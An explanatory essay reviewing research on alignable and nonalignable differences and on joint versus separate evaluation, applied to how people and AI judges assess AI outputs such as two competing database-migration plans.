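In those five tests, each person saw only one pair from each category, so the shares describe groups. A group can have circular preferences even if nobody in it does, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. If a third of people rank the clubs ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Kivetz and Simonson multiply the three shares to estimate that about 30% of people would have circular preferences among the health clubs, but this assumes that a person's three choices are independent. If everyone's preferences were consistent, the three shares could add up to as much as 200%. They add up to 201% for the health clubs and between 194% and 205% for the other categories. It would be a strange coincidence if people's tastes fell into just the right three rankings every time, but the group results alone can't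 rule it out.

Better evidence comes from studies in which the same person made all three choices, mixed in with unrelated ones. The predicted circle appeared in 28% of 94 people choosing computers, 14% of 142 choosing yogurts and 12% of 131 choosing phones. Someone choosing at random would complete that circle one time in eight, which is close to the last two figures. But random choosers would complete the opposite circle just as often, and only 2 of the 367 people did. So chance doesn't explain the predicted circles, though most people didn't choose in a circle. Kivetz and Simonson think the percentages are too low, since people who remember their earlier answers may try to stay consistent.

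The pattern also held when the layout changed. In the original tables, the words "Information Unavailable" or a dash marked every gap, which could have drawn attention to it. When the experimenters listed only the known facts, or put them in sentences, the circles were about as strong as before. This makes the result more relevant to AI-written plans, which don't flag what they leave out either. Layout can matter for related effects, however. *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice* (Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood, 2024) reports two online experiments with 954 people, in which making values easier or harder to compare changed how the surrounding options influenced a choice.

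People who found a decision easy had not necessarily decided well. They rated a choice as slightly harder when they had gone against the shared attribute (4.1 out of 10, compared with 3.4), and those who found the decision easy were more likely to have followed it (68% against 57%). A reviewer may find Plan A the obvious choice because downtime was easy to compare.

### When is it reasonable to discount a missing fact?

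Ignoring an attribute that is given for only one option can be sensible. Suppose you know that Club B is six minutes away but don't know where Club A is. If clubs in your town tend to be close together, Club A is probably nearby too, and Club B's short drive shouldn't count for much. How much the attribute should count depends on how far you should expect the missing value to be from the stated one.

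This defense can even justify the circle. When you see Club A beside Club B, which is a 6-minute drive away, you might guess that Club A is about 12 minutes away, halfway between 6 minutes and the middle of the range. When you see it beside Club C, which is 18 minutes away, the same method gives a guess of about 18 minutes. Each guess is reasonable, and together they have the same effect as counting unshared attributes at half weight. You would not be inconsistent, because each comparison gave you different information.

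Kivetz and Simonson tested this by giving everyone the same information. People studied three computers or three yogurts side by side, and only afterwards learned that one was out of stock. They had the same basis for guessing a missing value whichever option was unavailable, so if guesses had caused the circular preferences, those preferences should have disappeared. In every pair, between 63% and 68% of choices still went to the option that did better on the attribute listed for both.

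People can't have been filling each gap with an average value, because the circle reversed when the experimenters printed near-average values in the gaps of the computer table. Now 64% preferred B to A, 70% preferred C to B and 62% preferred A to C. The computer that was better on the originally shared attribute was usually worse on the other two, and people seem to have favored whichever was better on more attributes. The reversal also shows that complete tables can produce circles.

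Written explanations from 115 people also fit the defense badly. People counted a missing fact against an option in 20% of cases when that option was worse on the shared attribute, but in only 10% when it was better. They explicitly dismissed the gap in 1% of cases when the option was worse and 12% when it was better. One person wrote, "Usually driving time is not a problem for me". Another wrote of a club's missing driving time, "Too far and I wouldn't get there regardless of cost". Kivetz and Simonson conclude that people form a tentative preference from the shared attribute and then treat the gaps as serious or harmless, whichever supports that preference. They can't tell whether people do this before deciding or only when explaining the decision.

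The extra weight also persists when no facts are missing. In another study, 348 people made two choices with missing facts and then a third with none missing. Some of those choosing yogurts had compared them on taste in the first two choices, and others on vitamins. The last choice was between a yogurt that tasted better and one with more vitamins, and preferences differed by 26 percentage points depending on which attribute people had compared before. For computers, the difference was 15 points. After about ten minutes of other tasks, the difference was 23 points for yogurts and 12 for computers, though the last figure could be due to chance. Because the last choice had no missing facts, caution about missing values can't explain these differences.

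Asking people to rate each attribute's importance before they saw the options sometimes weakened circular preferences. The share preferring computer B to computer C fell from 64% to 43%, so the group's preferences no longer formed a circle. For yogurts, one of the three preferences weakened but another grew stronger. Circular preferences were also weaker among people who said they enjoy thinking hard.

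With AI outputs, how well the defense works depends on whether an omission leaves the reviewer uncertain. If Plan B also used the monitoring tool but left out what access the tool gets, its password might be just as permanent as Plan A's. A reviewer would then be right to give Plan A's password less weight, though it would be better to ask about Plan B's. In the original example, Plan B has no monitoring tool and so no such password. A reviewer who has read both plans knows that only Plan A gives an outside company permanent access, so the password should count in full.

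The defense also fails when the missing facts are likely to be bad. Kivetz and Simonson point out that a seller can choose which facts to leave out, so a shopper who treats an omission as neutral is being too generous. An AI system may have no motive to hide facts, but if a plan doesn't mention testing the backup, it is more likely that nobody will test it. The reviewer should then count the omission against the plan, regardless of what the other plan includes.

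## When do people give nonalignable differences equal or greater weight?

Adding a shape to a simple figure can make it look less like the original than changing one of its shapes does, although structural alignment predicts the opposite. Estes and Hasson (2001), in *Structural Alignment in Similarity and Difference of Simple Visual Stimuli*, showed people a figure and asked which of two altered versions was more similar to it. One version added a black triangle, which had no counterpart in the original. The other had an alignable difference: a white circle turned black, the shapes were rearranged, or a new shape replaced an old one. In a second experiment, people picked the version that differed more from the original.

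| Alignable change compared with the added triangle | Judged the alignable change more similar to the original | Judged the added triangle more different from the original |
|---|---|---|
| New shading | 74% | 72% |
| New arrangement | 69% | 68% |
| One shape replaced | 53% | 50% |

If alignable differences counted for more, every percentage in the table would be below 50%.

The first two rows aren't quite a fair test of the theory, because a new triangle adds an outline, a color and a position, while new shading changes only one attribute. The last row compares adding a whole shape with replacing one, and people split almost evenly. That result still contradicts the prediction, but less sharply. Defenders of the theory accept that size matters too, and give the example that an unmatched elephant may be more noticeable than a matched flea.

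Estes and Hasson reached the same conclusion in a fuller article, *The importance of being nonalignable* (2004). They accept that alignable and nonalignable differences are distinct, but found that nonalignable ones affected judgments of geometric figures more. In a third experiment, they found that the weight of a difference also depended on context.

### Did people match the shapes or count them?

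Jameson, Gentner and colleagues (2005) replied in *Clarifying the Role of Alignability in Similarity Comparisons* that people may have counted the shapes. If the original has two shapes, a version with one shape changed still has two, but a version with an added triangle has three. For someone who counts, two shapes against three is an alignable difference, and only the version with the triangle fails to match the original in number.

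Estes and Hasson had considered and rejected this. In one of their experiments, people rated figures in which an oval or a triangle either replaced a circle or appeared beside the original shapes. Whether the new shape was an oval or a triangle affected the ratings only when it replaced the circle. Estes and Hasson argued that if people had treated the added shapes as alignable, it should have mattered which one was added. But someone who counts shapes would treat an added oval and an added triangle alike, because either one makes three. Jameson and colleagues are therefore right that this result doesn't rule out counting.

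To look for direct evidence, they repeated the first experiment with 37 students at Northwestern University, who typed a reason after each choice. On average, students chose the two-shape version 76% of the time. They mentioned the number of shapes in 31% of their reasons and the extra shape in 40%. Mentioning number correlated with choosing the two-shape version (0.43), and mentioning the extra shape correlated with choosing the version that contained it (0.38). So people could notice the unmatched shape without counting it against the figure.

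But the students gave their reasons after choosing, and only someone who had picked the two-shape version could say that both figures have two shapes. Even if all 31 mentions of number went with two-shape choices, they would cover only about 41% of those 76 choices. In the rest, students may have counted without saying so, or the triangle may have put them off, as Estes and Hasson think.

Jameson and colleagues then gave 56 other students a richer figure, with nine shapes in a three-by-three grid. One altered version replaced one of these shapes, and the other added a tenth shape outside the grid. This time students chose the version with the extra shape 81% of the time, and only one student mentioned the number of shapes. The theory predicts this result, but Tversky's older formula can also predict it, because replacing a shape removes one and adds another, while adding a shape removes nothing.

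Jameson and colleagues predicted before their second experiment that number should matter less when the figures share a richer structure and when the change is proportionally smaller (nine to ten instead of two to three). Without advance predictions, researchers could make the theory fit either choice by deciding afterwards what people were matching. In discussing the results, they add a third possible reason, that there may be too many shapes to count at a glance. The nine-shape figures differed from the simple ones in all three ways, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

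Researchers could settle the dimension of comparison in advance by asking one group which parts correspond, then using the answers to predict another group's choices. In the database example, suppose two employees already have administrator passwords. A reviewer who counts the holders finds three under Plan A and two under Plan B, so the password becomes part of an alignable difference. If researchers decided whether reviewers had been counting only after seeing which plan they chose, they could make the theory fit any result.

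### Two boilers, or a boiler and a heat pump

Choices between products also depend on how similar the options are. Hafner, Elmes and Read (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Alignability Effects in Promoting Uptake of Energy-Efficient Technologies*, gave 206 people a choice between two heating systems, either two gas boilers or a boiler and a heat pump. A computer randomly made attributes alignable or nonalignable, which many earlier consumer studies had not done. If calories are always alignable, for example, an experiment can't separate the effect of alignment from people's interest in calories.

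Participants chose between two heating systems. One had the best possible values on four alignable attributes and the worst on four attributes listed only for it. The other had the worst values on the alignable attributes and the best on four attributes of its own. If the best value is worth 2 points and the worst 0, each system scores 8 on these attributes. But 86.3% preferred the system with better alignable attributes when both were boilers, compared with 49.5% when one was a boiler and the other a heat pump. Similarly, 79.8% preferred the snack with better alignable attributes when both were popcorn, compared with 52.9% when one was pretzels.

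The even split for unlike products may mean that people gave both kinds of difference equal weight, or that they ignored the attributes and chose based on a general preference for boilers or heat pumps. Because the product with the better alignable values was picked at random, either explanation would produce a result near 50%.

Hafner and colleagues offer another reason for the preference between similar products: people may assume that an attribute missing from one boiler's description has the value given for the other boiler. Copying every missing value would give the boiler with better alignable attributes 16 points and the other 8, so the preference would be reasonable. But when people filled in the blanks, they copied the other product's value only 37% of the time for two boilers and 27% for a boiler and a heat pump. Each attribute had three possible values, so random answers would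 match about 33% of the time. For snacks, people copied at nearly the same rate whether the products were similar or dissimilar. Copying therefore seems to explain little of the effect.

Xie, Mattila and Kerstetter, in *Use of Alignable and Nonalignable Attributes in Decision Making*, found nearly the opposite. They asked 86 students to choose popcorn for a party. When the same company made both popcorns, 51% preferred the one with better nonalignable attributes, compared with 29% when different companies made them. A second experiment, in which 58 students chose between hotels with either many or few shared properties, found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. Xie and colleagues suggest that when options are similar, people look for something that distinguishes one from the other.

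Hafner and colleagues suspect that the conflict comes from earlier researchers' fixed choice of attributes. But Xie and colleagues used the same popcorn attributes in both groups, so the choice of attributes can't by itself explain why naming the company changed people's preferences. The two results may concern different kinds of similarity, since the students Xie and colleagues tested always compared products of the same type, popcorn with popcorn or hotel with hotel.

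Two AI answers to the same request are probably similar in kind, like two boilers rather than a boiler and a heat pump. If the larger and better controlled experiment is the better guide, reviewers should be most likely to neglect a risk with no counterpart in the other output when the two outputs are otherwise similar. They might weigh Plan A's password more evenly with other differences if the alternative were a very different plan, such as leaving the database where it is and buying more storage.

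### Effort and knowledge

People also pay more attention to nonalignable differences when they have a reason to make an effort. In 2001, Zhang and Markman asked people to choose between popcorn brands. They told one group that researchers would combine their answers with thousands of others to describe the average consumer. They told the other that they were a select group whose answers would be crucial to products about to launch nearby. The first group relied more on alignable attributes. Zhang and Markman argue that people do the extra work of evaluating nonalignable attributes only when they feel involved.

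However, a motivated reviewer could spend the extra effort on matched attributes instead of unmatched features, by comparing more pairs or comparing each pair more precisely. Mantel and Kardes (1999), in *The Role of Direction of Comparison, Attribute-Based Processing, and Attitude-Based Processing*, examined two other influences on preference: which option people start from, and whether they compare individual attributes or overall attitudes. Tversky's formula already allows for the first, because the distinctive features of the starting item can have a different weight from those of the other item. The password might therefore count for more when a reviewer compares Plan A with Plan B than when the reviewer compares Plan B with Plan A, regardless of effort. An involvement effect found with one way of comparing may not hold with another.

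Knowledge, like involvement, seems to increase the weight people give nonalignable differences. *The Difference Between Differences* (Nam, Wang and Lee, 2012) reports four studies of experts and novices choosing between brands. Experts were especially likely to see nonalignable attributes as what distinguished the brands. They also looked for these attributes more actively and relied on them more than on alignable attributes when choosing. Novices preferred alignable attributes, but they used a nonalignable attribute more when the researchers motivated them or taught them about the product category.

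Zhang, Wen and Hou (2021), in *The Effect of Attribute Alignability on Product Purchase*, found that familiarity with a product can have this effect even without expertise. In their first experiment, with 132 usable responses, students said they were more likely to buy a mobile phone with better nonalignable attributes than one with better alignable attributes (4.58 against 4.10). For an invented "portable monitoring player", the preference reversed (3.91 against 4.72). The two products differ in more than familiarity, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

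In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues used digital cameras for all the students but explained each attribute in detail to only some of them. They also measured whether students saw themselves mainly as separate from other people (independent) or as connected to them (interdependent).

| Average intention to buy | Camera with better alignable attributes | Camera with better nonalignable attributes |
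|---|---|---|
| Interdependent, no explanation | 5.22 | 4.37 |
| Interdependent, with explanation | 4.27 | 5.47 |
| Independent, no explanation | 4.32 | 4.89 |
| Independent, with explanation | 4.16 | 4.70 |

The explanation reversed the preference of interdependent students. Independent students preferred the camera with better nonalignable attributes either way.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Before the students chose, the experimenters told them what alignable and nonalignable attributes were, which may have made them notice attributes they would otherwise have missed. Random assignment also put 132 students in the familiar group and 227 in the unfamiliar one, a split that would be very unlikely if each student had an even chance of joining either. The result is still encouraging for AI review, because a short explanation is much easier to provide than expertise.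 A reviewer who has just read what an outsider could do with an administrator password might give Plan A's password more weight, even though Plan B has nothing comparable.

### Distant outcomes and the wish to avoid harm

People pay more attention to nonalignable differences when they won't experience the outcome for a long time. Malkoc, Zauberman and Ulu (2005), in *Consuming Now or Later?*, found this in two experiments, one with hypothetical outcomes and one with real ones. The shift appeared in both people's choices and their written explanations, and differences in involvement did not explain it. The usual explanation is that people think about distant events more abstractly. This could help them compare unlike features, since a password and an hour offline are both threats to the business.

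In four studies, Sun, Keh and Lee (2019, *Shaping Consumer Preference Using Alignable Attributes*) found that nonalignable attributes had more influence on consumers with a promotion focus, which is a concern with gains and aspirations. Consumers with a prevention focus, which is a concern with avoiding losses and meeting obligations, relied more on alignable attributes. They tended to think more concretely, which made alignable attributes relatively easy for them to use. This result is awkward for safety review, which is also concerned with avoiding losses.

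A company that tells its reviewers to be careful and avoid mistakes probably encourages a prevention focus. If those reviewers behave like the consumers Sun and colleagues studied, they may examine the difference between two and six hours of downtime more closely and give the password less weight. However, those consumers were evaluating products, and a general wish to avoid harm might work differently when the unmatched feature is itself the harm.

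### Wrongs and sudden events

The clearest evidence that nonalignable differences can count for more comes from recent research on moral choices. In *Consumer Moral Decision Making*, Park, Cho and colleagues (2025) report eight studies with 2,861 participants. When trade-offs involved moral attributes, nonalignable differences affected choice more than alignable ones did. In one of their examples, Café A has friendly service and Café B has unwelcoming service, which is an alignable difference. Café A also sometimes makes billing errors, while Café B has comfortable seats. Park and colleagues call this pair of unrelated facts a nonalignable difference.

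Park and colleagues attribute this to people classifying each moral fact as good or bad, then counting wins and losses. Such a count could favor unmatched facts. Friendly service at Café A and unwelcoming service at Café B might count as one win for Café A, while the billing errors and the seats count separately, as a loss for Café A and a win for Café B. Counting also ignores degree, so a matched difference loses the advantage of being easy to measure.

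In another comparison, one option was more ethical but of lower quality, and people preferred it more strongly when its moral advantage was nonalignable. The choice between Plan A and Plan B is similar if the reviewer thinks it is wrong to give an outside company permanent access to customers' records. Plan B is then more ethical but has worse downtime, and Plan A's password could count for more because it has no counterpart in Plan B. A reviewer who sees the password as a technical setting would not react this way. Similarly, annotators of other AI outputs may punish an answer that deceives the user even if the other answer has nothing comparable, but overlook an unmatched line of code that deletes backups.

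The kind of difference people prefer also depends on what they are trying to explain. When asked why one shop employee is better with customers than another, people prefer an explanation that gives a value for both, such as how often each worked alongside the owner. When asked why one employee bought into the business and the other didn't, they prefer a fact given for only one of them. This may have less to do with alignment than with people matching gradual causes to gradual effects and yes-or-no causes to yes-or-no effects. Under either explanation, a reviewer is likely to think of the password sooner when asked why Plan A might leak customer records and Plan B wouldn't than when asked why one plan would cause more disruption than the other.

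### A security engineer, an annotator and a user

The expert security engineer should give the password the most weight, because expertise and familiarity both favor nonalignable differences, although the engineer's duty to prevent harm may favor alignable ones. But the engineer may also weigh the password properly because they check who gets access in every plan. In that case the password has a counterpart in the other plan, and the difference is alignable. An engineer who is better at weighing unmatched facts should also weigh an unfamiliar danger properly, while one who relies on a mental list of familiar questions might not.

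Hurried annotators are the most likely to neglect the password. They know that a company will pool their preference labels with thousands of others, which is close to what Zhang and Markman told their less involved group. They often compare two outputs that the same model wrote for the same request, and may know little about the subject. Only the popcorn result of Xie and colleagues clearly suggests the opposite. An AI company could test part of this cheaply by telling half its annotators that their judgments will decide which model it releases, and comparing how often the two groups reject a plan with an unmatched risk.

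It is harder to predict how much weight a user approving an agent's plan will give a nonalignable difference. The user owns the database, so involvement should be high, and in the studies by Nam and colleagues, motivation alone helped novices use a nonalignable attribute. But shoppers can usually tell whether an extra feature is useful to them, while a user who doesn't know what an administrator password gives access to could think hard about it and still give it almost no weight. An agent also usually starts work as soon as it gets consent. If the research on distant outcomes applies here, the user would give the password less weight than if the migration were planned for next year.

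## Does judging outputs side by side give different verdicts from judging them one at a time?

Most of the experiments described so far gave people two options at once, so they don't show whether a reviewer who never sees Plan B would treat Plan A's password differently. Other researchers have compared the two situations directly and found that people can prefer one option when they see both together and the other when they see each alone.

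### A bigger dictionary with a torn cover

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students at two Chicago universities to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller dictionary offered more on average than those who saw the bigger one. This second difference was weak by itself, since chance alone would produce one as large about one time in ten. But the change in preference between the two situations was much too big to be chance.

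Hsee attributes the change to evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. A student who sees one dictionary therefore judges it mostly by its condition, while a student who sees both can tell that one has twice as many entries and takes that into account.

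The result might have arisen because a cover is either torn or not, while the number of entries is a matter of degree. Hsee therefore ran a similar experiment in which both attributes were numbers. Students set a salary for a programmer who would work in an unfamiliar language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. The students said they understood the grades much better than the program counts (3.7 against 2.1 on a four-point scale). *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), a review of this research, reports that students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the experienced programmer and $32,700 to the one with better grades. Students who saw both offered $33,200 to the experienced programmer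 and $31,200 to the other.

The best evidence for the explanation comes from an experiment with CD players, in which Hsee made the reversal disappear. One player held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All 202 students learned that less distortion means better sound, but only some also learned that most players fall between 0.002% and 0.012%.

| Average price offered | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
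|---|---|---|
| No range given, one player seen | $212 | $256 |
| No range given, both seen | $228 | $204 |
| Range given, one player seen | $222 | $177 |
| Range given, both seen | $222 | $186 |

Students who saw one player without the range paid for disc capacity, which they understood. Students who were given the range could tell that 0.01% was near the worst on the market, and they preferred the better sound whether they saw one player or two.

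Hsee and colleagues also measured how much such background information matters when people judge one option alone. They asked 294 students to rate a college applicant from a single score on an unfamiliar exam. When students knew nothing else about the exam, ratings for 1,100 and 1,400, the lowest and highest scores used, differed by 0.7 points on a ten-point scale. The difference grew to 2.3 points when students knew the exam's average score, and to 5.3 when they knew its best and worst scores.

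In a study that Hsee and colleagues cite, each person was asked about saving only one number of birds a year from oil ponds. People offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A reviewer who judges plans one at a time might likewise be about as alarmed by a plan that could leak 2,000 customer records as by one that could leak 200,000.

### How evaluability differs from alignability

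Unlike alignability, evaluability doesn't depend on what the other option contains. Hsee's description of the dictionaries had a row for defects, which listed one as like new and the other as having a torn cover. The tear was therefore an alignable difference, like the number of entries, so a missing counterpart can't explain why the tear mattered less when students saw both books.

The database plans can supply an example of every combination.

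| | Easy to judge alone | Hard to judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart in the other plan | One plan says the backup is tested, the other says it isn't | Two hours offline against six |
| No counterpart | The permanent password, for a security engineer | The same password, for a user who doesn't know what it opens |

Suppose again that Plan A's four fewer hours offline are worth 4 points and that its password counts 10 points against it. Reviewers who see only one plan each may have little idea how long a migration normally takes, so they may give downtime only a quarter of its proper weight. If they are engineers, they will still recognize a dangerous password on sight.

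| | Downtime | Password | Plan A's lead over Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each plan judged alone | +1 | −10 | −9 |
| Side by side, with downtime at full weight | +4 | −10 | −6 |
| Side by side, with the password also at 30% weight | +4 | −3 | +1 |

The weights are invented, but they show what each idea contributes. Evaluability explains why Plan A gains from the comparison, because its short downtime now looks good. In this example, Plan A still wins only if reviewers also discount the password for having no counterpart. So judging side by side gives more weight to a quantity that means little by itself, and may give less weight to a defect that people recognize on sight.

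Judging Plan A alone wouldn't help a user who doesn't know what an administrator password gives access to. That user might do better to see Plan A beside Plan C, whose temporary password shows that the monitoring tool doesn't need permanent access. Judging Plan A alone also wouldn't help much with the untested backup, because a missing sentence is hard to notice.

*Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) comes closest to testing a defect in one option that has no counterpart in the other. In one experiment, 104 students priced dinner sets in a clearance sale. Both sets had the same 24 intact plates and bowls. The larger set also had eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it contained everything in the smaller set plus seven more usable pieces. Students who saw only one set offered an average of $23.25 if it was the larger and $32.69 if it was the smaller. Students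 who saw both offered $32.03 for the larger and $29.70 for the smaller.

The smaller set had no cups or saucers, so the broken ones in the larger set had no counterpart. The broken pieces seem to have hurt the larger set badly when students judged it alone and hardly at all when they judged the two sets together. We would expect this if people neglect unmatched defects in a comparison. However, the students were right to neglect these defects, because a buyer can throw away a broken saucer and keep the good cups. A company that adopts Plan A for its short downtime can't ignore the password in the same way.

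The experiment also can't show how much it mattered that the broken cups had no counterpart in the other set, because no student compared two sets that both had broken cups. Hsee found the same kind of reversal with ice cream, where neither serving had a part the other lacked. Students who saw only one serving offered $1.66 for 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup and $2.26 for 7 ounces overflowing a 5-ounce cup. Students who saw both offered $1.85 for the 8-ounce serving and $1.56 for the 7-ounce one.

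### Which verdict is the better one?

In the dinnerware and ice cream experiments, people got the better answer when they saw both options. Hsee and colleagues think comparison usually helps because it makes trade-offs explicit. But they describe an exception, in which a shopper compares two loudspeakers in a store and picks the ugly one because it sounds very slightly better. At home, with no other speaker to listen to, the shopper can't hear the advantage and has to look at the ugly speaker every day.

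Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that neither way of judging is reliable and that the right choice depends on the goal. People judging one option may ignore something important because they can't assess it, while people judging two may give too much weight to whatever the comparison makes obvious. In one study, people comparing two candidates for Congress chose the one who would create 5,000 jobs but had a criminal conviction over the one who would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. When they rated the candidates separately, they preferred the one with the clean record. The comparison may have helped people weigh the conviction properly or distracted them from it, and we can't tell which from the reversal alone.

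*On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), a Conversable Economist blog post on the paper, quotes Sunstein on how sellers can exploit both situations. A seller showing one product should pair a good feature that buyers can judge with a bad one they can't. A seller showing two should invite an easy comparison on something that sounds important, even if it makes little difference to the buyer's life. An AI agent that offers a user two plans also decides what the user will compare. If it presents Plan A beside a slower but otherwise similar plan, it makes the downtime prominent, whether or not anyone designed it to.

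Hsee's most relevant example for training AI models is a novelist who has written two versions of a book and asks a critic to read both and pick the better one. The critic could have the same taste as the public and still pick the wrong version, because readers will see only one. Like the critic, annotators compare two answers, while most users see only one.

This is a good reason to distrust side-by-side verdicts on tone or length, which matter because of how an answer strikes someone who reads it alone. It applies less to hidden risks, since a stolen password does the same damage whether or not the user ever saw Plan B. The only reason to evaluate risks separately is that reviewers may find some of them easier to take seriously when nothing else competes for their attention.

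### When people score AI answers and also compare them

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two methods on the same answers from an early language model. Human annotators scored each answer from 1 to 7. In a separate task, annotators picked the better of two answers or called them equal. The scores also imply a preference, since an answer with a 5 beats one with a 4. Across 500 pairs, the implied preference differed from the stated one 59% of the time.

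The two methods were less opposed than that figure suggests. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, while in only 14% did they produce opposite winners.

People also disagree when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's side-by-side choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to scores and comparisons gives 40.6% + ½ × 45.0% = 63.1%, so switching methods seems to have changed the verdicts about as much as switching annotators did. This suggests that much of the 59% disagreement between methods is ordinary noise, though the check is rough because the two figures may not pool the same number of people's answers.

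Ties also cause disagreement when everyone is comparing pairs. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of AI answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a winner. When two people both picked a winner, they agreed well.

It isn't clear from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues which kind of feature annotators weighed more heavily in each format. In their summary, they write that annotators gave denser answers higher scores when rating them alone but preferred accuracy when comparing. In one of their examples, however, annotators preferred the denser answer side by side and marked it down when scoring it alone.

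Whether people judged answers side by side or one at a time affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. Human judges compared the picks with answers from a stronger model. The comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the score-trained model's picks won 39.2%, and random picks won 33.9%. When people scored the answers one at a time instead, the two reward models improved on random picks by almost the same amount (4.3 and 5 percentage points).

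A more controlled study of people used art instead of AI outputs. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as brushwork and composition. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Experts agreed more on the rankings derived from their comparisons than on those derived from their scores (0.795 against 0.697, where 1 is perfect agreement). They made far more comparisons than ratings, but comparisons still produced more agreement when Zhao and colleagues equalized the numbers. The paper also cites a study of machine translation in which annotators agreed more when they judged translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time.

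AI companies have good reason to want reviewers' labels to agree, but labels can agree and still be wrong. If every reviewer overlooks the password because Plan B has nothing like it, their labels will agree perfectly. No known experiment has planted a risk in an AI output and checked whether people catch it more often when they see that output by itself or next to another.

### AI judges and distracting style

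Researchers have tested AI judges more thoroughly than human ones because models are cheap to run. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues used four open models as judges. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts, and asked again. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

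Some of this steadiness may come from missing differences, since a judge that gives most answers the same score will rarely change its verdict on which is better. In another test, both answers followed all their formatting instructions and differed only in style, so a tie was the right verdict. Judges gave the two answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

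But bluntness can't be the whole explanation. Tripathi and colleagues also paired a correct answer with an assertive one that broke one or more of its three formatting instructions. The assertive tone made the two larger judges much less accurate when they compared the answers, particularly if the faulty answer broke only one or two instructions. The tone hardly affected their accuracy when they scored each answer separately.

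Side-by-side comparisons can also lead to circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, as happened with the people choosing health clubs. Separate scores can't produce this pattern. Tripathi and colleagues found circular preferences in 8% to 11% of cases when two Llama 3 models compared outputs as judges.

An older study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), shows that separate scoring has drawbacks too. It tested models that are now well out of date on two collections of answer pairs that people had already judged. One contained ordinary answers. In the other, one answer in each pair looked impressive but didn't do what the user had asked. The study also tried a combined method, in which the model wrote an assessment of each answer without seeing the other, then used those assessments to compare the two.

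| Share of verdicts matching people's | Scored one at a time | Side by side | Separate notes, then side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading answers, GPT-3.5 | 52% | 36% | 54% |
| Misleading answers, GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 81% |
| Misleading answers, GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 86% |
| Ordinary answers, GPT-3.5 | 52% | 61% | 61% |
| Ordinary answers, GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 65% |
| Ordinary answers, GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 70% |

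Side-by-side judging was more accurate than one-at-a-time judging for ordinary answers but less accurate for misleading ones. GPT-3.5 got only 36% of the misleading pairs right, when guessing would get 50%, so the comparison led it toward the bad answer. The gap had shrunk to two points by GPT-4o and may be smaller in current models.

Jeong and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 100 wrong side-by-side verdicts. In 64 of them, the model correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer but weighed the fault badly and chose that answer anyway. If human reviewers fail in the same way, highlighting the password in Plan A won't be enough to stop them from choosing that plan.

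However, these experiments don't test alignability. Every answer has a tone, so an assertive answer and a plain one differ on a shared dimension. A failure to do what the user asked may or may not have a counterpart in the other answer, and neither study separated the two cases. The results fit the broader worry that a difference that is easy to compare can outweigh a serious fault, but they come from models, and people may behave differently.

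### Scoring each output before choosing

In the method that Jeong and colleagues tried, the model wrote notes on each answer without seeing the other. GPT-3.5 got 54% of the pairs right this way, but only 38% when it wrote its notes with both the misleading and correct answers in view. Writing the notes separately made no difference for GPT-4o. A human reviewer could copy the method by writing down what is wrong with Plan A before opening Plan B. The password would then be in the notes before the comparison, though the reviewer could still decide that four hours offline mattered more.

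Companies combine scores and comparisons when they collect training data. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a Cohere language model, describes how annotators score two answers to the same request. If the scores differ and the better answer falls short of the top mark, the annotator writes an improved version of it. Cohere then builds preference pairs only from answers with different scores, including the improved versions.

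The same person scores both answers, so this isn't separate evaluation in Hsee's sense. Hsee and colleagues point out that someone who judges options in turn may remember the earlier one and compare the two. Both answers also come from the same model, and their similarity may lead annotators to rely on alignable differences, as it did for people choosing between two boilers.

The rewriting step might help more than the scores do. An annotator who has to improve Plan B must read it closely and think about what a good migration would include. They might add a test of the backup, which comparing the two plans would never have suggested. The resulting preference pair would favor a plan that tests its backup over one that doesn't.

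But this happens only if the scores differ. An annotator who notices that neither plan includes a test of the backup might give both the same low score. The pair would then count as a tie, so nobody would rewrite either plan, and Cohere's preference pairs would not reflect the problem.

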